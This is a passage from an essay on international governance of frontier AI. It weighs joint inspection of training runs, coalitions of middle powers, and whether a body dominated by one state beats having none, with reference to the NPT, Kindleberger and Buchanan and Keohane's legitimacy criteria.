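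A laboratory in Singapore that used American chips would still need replacements and export licences from the United States. Both powers could also put pressure on a small host that trades heavily with them. If the laboratory held the world's most advanced AI, the host itself would gain considerable power. Spreading the work over several sites would reduce that risk, but would give thieves more places to steal the model from.

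A neutral site also makes joining less attractive to the leading country. Partly for this reason, Forethought's proposal places half of the project's computers in the United States.

### Inspection that rivals can repeat

While the other safeguards try to make an organisation's staff trustworthy, joint inspection reduces the need to trust them because each side checks for itself. Under American-Soviet arms treaties such as START, the two governments inspected each other's missile sites. In MIRI's *Summary*, both American and Chinese inspectors on site must approve any training run large enough to need monitoring. Each country would also use its own satellites and intelligence services.

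This works best when the rule is based on something both sides can count. One H100 chip can perform 989 trillion operations a second, so 16 of them running at full speed, at about 1.6 × 10¹⁶ operations a second, would need two years to reach the ban threshold of 10²⁴ FLOP. The draft can therefore leave clusters of this size unmonitored. American and Chinese engineers would get the same answer from this calculation even if they distrusted each other's governments.

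Setting the limit takes judgment as well as arithmetic. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computation needed to reach a given level of capability falls threefold each year. If that continued for two years, a model that once needed 10²⁴ operations would need about 1.1 × 10²³, and a fixed limit would allow systems as capable as some it once blocked. The draft restricts research to slow this progress and lets the Director-General tighten the limit for 30 days. After that, either power could end the change with a veto, and so weaken the rule even if it could not falsify the measurements.

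Joint approval also lets each power obstruct the other's harmless projects, and it does not protect third countries if the two agree to overlook each other's breaches. *A Model for Governing the AI Frontier (Part II)* (Martin and Kelly, 2026) proposes limits on frontier AI that outsiders can audit independently. Adding inspectors from a few other states to each team would also provide an outside check, though the two powers would have to trust more people with their secrets.

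### Middle powers acting together

Countries that cannot match the United States or China may still have something that one of them needs. In *Brokerage in the Black Box*, Tran (2026) studies "technological swing states", countries such as South Korea, Singapore and India that have technical capacity and room to deal with both sides. She argues that AI systems are so opaque that rivals cannot readily verify each other's claims about them, which creates an opportunity for countries that can run credible audits and certification schemes. These countries can also delay their commitments or side with different powers on different issues.

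A single country is easy to pressure or buy off, so Forethought recommends that other democracies form a coalition before they negotiate with the United States. Their strongest leverage is the chip supply chain. ASML's machines and Taiwan's factories are currently irreplaceable, whereas in 1964 the United States led its allies in every important satellite technology. If the coalition could credibly threaten to withhold supplies, staying out would be worth less to the United States. In the earlier calculation of how much control a state would demand, a worse alternative to joining cut the American demand from half to a quarter.

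The coalition has less to threaten China with, since export controls already deny China much of this equipment. It could offer to relax the controls in return for Chinese participation, but the United States would probably object.

Acting as a bloc protects states against private threats and the buying of individual votes, provided they stay together. The United States could offer the Netherlands or Japan a better, separate deal, much as it used Canada, Japan and Australia to balance Europe in 1964. A coalition of chip-making countries would also mainly represent rich countries. Its members might accept a large share of the benefits and leave Brazil and Kenya no better off.

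### The price of the leader's consent

Each limit on the leading state's control makes membership less valuable to it, so the strongest safeguards are the hardest to get into a treaty. Publishing dissent and declaring interests reduce that value very little unless the state plans to interfere. Joint inspection can even make joining easier if it protects commercial secrets and proves that a rival is complying. Vote caps and the loss of a veto reduce the value of membership much more, because they affect the decisions the state cares about most.

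Postponing the expensive safeguards, as Intelsat did, lowers their price. Suppose that a body is worth 8 a year to the leading state while that state controls it, and 3 a year afterwards. Staying out is worth 5 a year. If the state looks ten years ahead and keeps control for the first *t* years, it will join only if

8*t* + 3(10 − *t*) ≥ 50.

It must therefore keep control for at least four years. If the other members want stronger safeguards, which would reduce the later value to 2, they must wait five years.

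Such a design works only if the leading state stays after it loses control, when membership is worth 3 a year to it and leaving is worth 5. Intelsat's satellites were of little use without ground stations in other countries, which gave the United States a reason to stay. A state with enough chips might have no such reason. MIRI's plan requires a year's notice before withdrawal, during which the council can stop the departing state from keeping the means to build superintelligence. But the United States or China would still have its veto on the council during that year.

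Delay may also harm the other members more in AI than it did in satellites. Forethought notes that the United States might refuse to give up influence later if its lead were growing. If AI speeds up AI research, the first four years could determine which country stays ahead, before the others gain their votes.

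## Whether a dominated body is better than none

If a leading state rejects every safeguard that would reduce its control, other countries can join on its terms, hold out for a fairer body, set up their own, or do without one. To compare these choices, suppose a safety rule bars each country from any training run larger than its largest so far. This would make everyone safer, because nobody could use more compute to surpass today's most powerful models. But it would also keep the leading country in first place and prevent countries that had never trained a large model from ever doing so.

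### Four situations

An impartial body would probably set the same ceiling for every country and enforce it evenly. A body dominated by the leading state would adopt the freeze described above, and might sometimes overlook the leader's own large runs. Rival bodies, each led by a different power, would limit their own side's companies but relax the limits whenever the other side seemed to be pulling ahead. With no body, neither side would face any limits.

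The figures below are invented. They show what countries other than the leader might expect to lose over ten years, on a scale where a worldwide AI catastrophe is a loss of 100.

| Situation | Chance of catastrophe | Expected loss from catastrophe | Cost of the limits | Total loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Impartial body | 3% | 3 | 1 | 4 |
| Body dominated by one power | 5% | 5 | 3 | 8 |
| Rival bodies | 8% | 8 | 1 | 9 |
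| No body | 10% | 10 | 0 | 10 |

Here the dominated body is slightly better for the other countries than rival bodies or none, but they lose 8 under it, compared with 4 under an impartial one. If they hold out for an impartial body and the leader walks away, no body forms and they lose 10. Holding out is worthwhile only if the chance that the leader gives in is above one in three.

The ranking also depends on how long the freeze lasts, because the other countries lose 0.3 each year it is in place. If the danger passes after ten years but the freeze stays, the dominated body becomes worse for them than rival bodies after about 13 years, and worse than no body after about 17.

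### The case for accepting domination

The argument for joining a dominated body has three premises:

- Some AI risks harm everyone.
- Only the leading states can reduce those risks.
- The leading states will act only through bodies they largely control.

It follows that a dominated body can make most people safer than they would be without one.

*International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (Finke, 2026) treats the main dangers as threats to everyone, including people in states that develop no AI. An engineered pandemic would cross borders, so the freeze would protect Kenyans as well as Americans. But it would do nothing about surveillance or job losses caused by existing systems, which may worry many governments more.

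The claim that only leading states can reduce the risks is roughly true today, because the United States and China have most of the compute, but this may change. MIRI cites an estimate that the compute needed for a given capability falls threefold a year. If that continues, in a little over six years a developer could match today's best models with a thousandth of the compute. Many more countries could then build dangerous systems, and the leading states would need their cooperation. Chesterman (2026) adds in *Architecture Without an Architect?* that private firms decide what to build, how fast, and with what safeguards. A leading state can therefore reduce the danger only if it can and will restrain its own companies.

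The premise about control is the weakest. A government can limit its own companies by domestic law, without an international body. It needs one when it wants other countries to accept limits too, which gives those countries bargaining power. The United States accepted a smaller share of the votes in Intelsat once its partners were in a stronger position. A state that says it will join only a body it controls may mean it, but it has good reason to say so even if it would settle for less.

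A dominated body *can* make people safer, but a freeze that exempted the leader's largest training runs would not cover the most dangerous ones.

### Kindleberger's stabiliser

The economist Charles Kindleberger gave the best-known argument for relying on a leading state. In *The World in Depression* (1973), he argued that the Great Depression was so deep and long because no country stabilised the world economy. Eichengreen and DeLong's *New preface to Charles Kindleberger, The World in Depression 1929-1939* quotes his verdict: "In 1929, the British couldn't and the United States wouldn't." A stabiliser would keep its market open to goods that others could not sell, lend abroad during slumps, and supply money in a panic.

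Webb and Krasner (1989), in *Hegemonic stability theory*, explain that economic stability is a public good, which benefits every country whether or not it helps to provide it. A small country's contribution hardly changes the outcome, so it is tempted to leave the work to others. Only a very large country has both the power and the motive to supply the good by itself. AI safety is similar in that restraint by Brazil alone would barely reduce the danger, while restraint by the United States or China would reduce it a great deal.

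The comparison is weaker on who bears the burden. Kindleberger's stabiliser accepts a burden for the sake of the system, such as buying foreign goods during a recession. Under the freeze, the leader gives up larger runs but keeps its lead, and everyone else gives up the chance to catch up. *The limits of hegemonic stability theory* (Snidal, 1985) separates "benevolent" from "coercive" versions of the theory, and the freeze could fit either. *Leading Questions* (Pahre) tested models of leadership against periods between 1815 and 1967 and found that a leading state harms others when it has many allies, but benefits the world economy when it lacks them. If the same holds for AI, a body made up mostly of one power's allies deserves extra suspicion.

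Cooperation does not always need a single leader, either. The American share of the industrial democracies' output fell from 58% in 1953 to 40% in 1970. Webb and Krasner found that trade kept growing faster than output, although Kindleberger, Krasner and the political scientist Robert Gilpin all expected the decline to make the world economy less open and less stable. *Hegemons, Leaders and Followers* (1997) uses game theory to show how several leaders can supply a public good together, as the United States and China might.

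Kindleberger hoped for American leadership, European leadership, or international institutions with real authority. He found the institutions more attractive than leadership by either power, but perhaps the least likely of the three. He feared that two powers would compete to lead, that neither would lead, or that each would keep a veto and propose nothing. WAICO and Pax Silica already look something like that competition, and a council on which the United States and China each had a veto could end in the deadlock he feared.

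### Borrowed authority and a lasting lead

Suppose the leading state wanted to stop Indian companies from training larger models. Without an international body, it would have to threaten India directly, and everyone could see whose interest the threat served. If a body it dominated prohibited the training under a safety rule, India would be breaking an international rule by allowing it, and governments with no quarrel with India might help enforce the rule. The body's authority would apply to the whole rule, including the part that protects the leading state's position without improving safety. Realists would expect this of any institution, but a government that believed the rule was purely about safety would be misled.

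The freeze could also matter more in AI than in most technologies, because a lead may reinforce itself. RAND uses the term "decisive economic advantage" for an early lead in advanced AI that lasts because the leader keeps reinvesting its gains. Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* explains one way this could happen. If growth speeds up as an economy gets larger, the larger of two economies pulls further ahead, whereas their relative sizes would stay the same if both grew at the same steady rate.

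For example, suppose two economies start at sizes 2 and 1, and each grows continuously at a yearly rate of 5% times its current size. The larger starts out growing at 10% a year and the smaller at 5%. After five years their sizes are 4 and 1.33, so the larger is three times the size of the smaller. After eight years they are 10 and 1.67, so it is six times the size. Forethought thinks a leader in AI could eventually produce more than 99% of the world's output, but only if it tried hard to.

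A cap on training could slow this process, since the leader could no longer use larger runs to extend its lead. It would not stop the leader from earning more with its existing models or buying more chips to run them. The freeze would therefore entrench the leader most if it limited only training. Asterisk's *Beware the Permanent Periphery* describes the corresponding fear that countries with unprepared institutions will face lasting irrelevance.

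Both powers have given others reason to worry. The White House's *Artificial Intelligence and the Great Divergence* (2026) describes the administration as laying the groundwork for "American AI dominance". China's national AI plan of 2017 set the goal of becoming the world's main centre of AI innovation by 2030. Each aim gives the country that holds it a motive to prolong a freeze that kept it ahead, though neither shows that a body led by that country would be a sham.

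If a body excludes some states or ranks them below others, they may build their own. *World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO)* (2026) draws on a 2014 theory by the political scientists Julia Morse and Robert Keohane, who call this "competitive regime creation". States may also leave. The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 allowed Japan three tons of battleships for every five tons it allowed Britain or America. Japan gave notice in 1934, and the treaty ended two years later. Finke still considers the treaty a relative success, which is fair if a 14-year freeze is better than an immediate arms race.

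### The nuclear freeze

The Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT) is the closest real case to the invented rule. According to *The Nuclear Club*, the treaty closed the list of recognised nuclear powers on 1 January 1967, when it comprised the United States, the Soviet Union, Britain, France and China. Other members promised never to acquire nuclear weapons. In return, the five promised to help them with peaceful nuclear technology and to work towards disarmament. The Arms Control Association's *The NPT at 50* quotes Argentina's description of the treaty as "the disarmament of the disarmed".

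The superpowers could not simply dictate these terms. Nobody could force the other states to give up the right to build the weapons, so the rules had to satisfy those states' core interests too (Carnegie Endowment, 2010). Coe and Vaynman (2015) argue that the arrangement worked both because the superpowers colluded to coerce a few states and because most states complied voluntarily under the bargain.

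The record of this unequal treaty is encouraging, but it is uncertain whether the treaty has made people safer. CSIS's *Has the Nuclear Nonproliferation Treaty Limited The Spread of Nuclear Weapons?* notes that only North Korea has withdrawn, and that no country has produced nuclear weapons while subject to the treaty and its inspections. But states that never wanted the weapons would have been the most willing to sign, so a low number of new nuclear powers does not show what the treaty itself achieved. CSIS's *Statistically Identifying the NPT’s Effect on Nuclear Proliferation* reports that quantitative studies of the treaty's effect have reached conflicting results.

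The evidence of entrenchment is clearer. The NPT initially ran for 25 years, after which its members had to decide whether to extend it. *A subtle call to greatness* recounts how the United States outmanoeuvred a large majority of states in 1995 to make the treaty permanent, without conditions. The five nuclear powers it recognises still have their weapons. Dissatisfied states later negotiated a treaty banning nuclear weapons. Finke counts 95 signatories, none of which has nuclear weapons.

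An AI freeze would probably be harder to sustain than the nuclear one. The superpowers agreed on keeping other countries from getting nuclear weapons, and the Quincy Institute's *Prospects and Problems for Reinvigorating Superpower Nuclear Cooperation* warns that rivalry is now eroding that cooperation. AI models, unlike warheads, are also useful in hospitals and factories, so countries would give up much more by staying behind.

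### Buchanan and Keohane's standard

Buchanan and Keohane (2006), in *The Legitimacy of Global Governance Institutions*, offer a way to tell which unequal bodies deserve support. They define legitimacy as the right to rule. If a body has it, people have a reason to follow its rules even when they do not think a particular rule is a good one. Buchanan and Keohane deliberately ask for less than justice, because people disagree about what justice requires and because progress towards it needs working institutions. They propose three main criteria:

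- Minimal moral acceptability: the body does not persist in serious injustices, above all violations of the least controversial human rights, such as physical security and subsistence.
- Comparative benefit: the body provides benefits that people could not otherwise get. Its claim weakens if a feasible alternative would provide much greater ones without excessive costs of switching.
- Institutional integrity: the body's conduct does not grossly contradict its own procedures and goals. Buchanan and Keohane cite Stone's finding that the IMF relaxed enforcement in the 1990s for countries with powerful patrons.

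A body that ran the freeze would not fail the moral test merely because it declined to supply poor countries with AI. Buchanan and Keohane warn against assuming that an institution has a duty to help just because it could. But the body might well fail the test if it forced a country to sign by shutting down the systems that the country's hospitals relied on.

Comparative benefit is harder to judge. In the invented figures, the dominated body does better than no body, but a single ceiling for all countries might make people just as safe while disadvantaging the countries behind less. The leader would need to show that letting more countries reach the ceiling would add real danger. If the leader simply refused a common ceiling, that alternative would no longer be feasible, and the freeze would pass the test because of that refusal. This is a weakness in the criterion, since it lets the strongest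 state limit the alternatives to which others can compare its offer.

A body that promised to restrain all large training runs and then ignored the leader's would fail the integrity test. But Buchanan and Keohane weigh the criteria together, and would accept a body that failed one or two if there was no feasible alternative, the situation without it would be bad enough, and it was able and willing to improve.

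They concede that respect for basic human rights does not answer the complaint that rich countries dominate international bodies and take too large a share of the benefits. Their remedy is for a body to justify its controversial policies in public and give outsiders the information they need to challenge its goals and whom it answers to. If it persistently withholds that information, people should presume it is illegitimate. Accountability alone is not enough, since they note that the World Bank has long been highly accountable to its biggest donors.

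The standard also presumes that a legitimate body has the continuing consent of democracies that respect rights. This is hard to apply to AI, because China is not a democracy and no cap would work without China. Buchanan and Keohane accept that the consent of democracies is not sufficient, because democracies tend to be richer and may neglect foreigners. They also doubt that a weak state's consent means much when staying out would leave it much worse off. Still, they think weak states are generally safer from powerful ones inside institutions than outside them.

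By this standard, countries could tolerate a freeze under which the leader had extra votes and stayed ahead for a few years, if inspectors held the leader's companies to the limit and published what they found. Finke suggests ending an agreement after five years, with a possible two-year extension, unless its members agree on the conditions for relaxing it. A freeze with no end date, or with exceptions for the leader's riskiest runs, would be intolerable whether Washington or Beijing ran it.

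### Several bodies instead of one

Countries might avoid depending on one dominated body by setting up several that overlap. The Carnegie Endowment's *Envisioning a Global Regime Complex to Govern Artificial Intelligence* (2024) argues that AI raises too many kinds of problems for one institution, and that separate bodies can have different members and adapt faster. *Aiming for AI Interoperability* (2026) cites Elinor Ostrom's research, which found that groups successfully managed water and fisheries without a single point of control. Overlap also seems to protect against capture, because a state that controls one body still has to deal with the others.

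How much protection several bodies give depends on what they do. Suppose there are three, and a powerful state has a 30% chance of capturing each, independently of the others.

| What the state wants | Bodies it must capture | Chance of success |
|---|---|---|
| To control a single body | The only one | 30% |
| To suppress a warning that any of three could issue | All three | 2.7% |
| To win a majority vote among three | At least two | 21.6% |
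| To get approval from any one of three | At least one | 65.7% |

Overlap between bodies makes capture much less useful if each body can publish its own warning. But if a company can choose which body approves its model, three bodies are worse than one, because a state needs to capture only the weakest. Governments can likewise choose the forum with the least demanding rules. The Carnegie Endowment calls this forum shopping and adds that dissatisfied states may set up alternatives that undermine the original bodies. Chesterman similarly writes that companies tend to move to more permissive jurisdictions.

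Requiring approval from all three bodies would prevent this and return the state's chance of getting a dangerous model through to 2.7%. But a rival could then block a safe model by capturing any one of the bodies, and would have a 65.7% chance of doing so. Overlapping bodies are therefore better suited to issuing warnings than to granting permissions.

The 2.7% figure also assumes that the bodies are independent. If they share donors, test results and a small pool of experts, the same pressure might capture all three, and the chance of that would be close to 30% again. *World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO)* cites a 2025 survey of more than a hundred AI institutions, which found them concentrated in Europe and only weakly specialised. Having many bodies also does not ensure that they reach everyone. Chesterman cites a 2024 UN estimate that about a hundred countries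 were party to none of the seven most important AI initiatives.

*High vs. Low AGI* (2025) objects that opposed security blocs with incompatible aims, rather than overlapping bodies, govern the most strategic AI. If an American-led body and a Chinese-led body each tested only their own side's models, neither side's models would get a second opinion. Overlap would help only if at least two bodies that answer to different governments examined the same model and each had the right to publish its findings without the other's consent.
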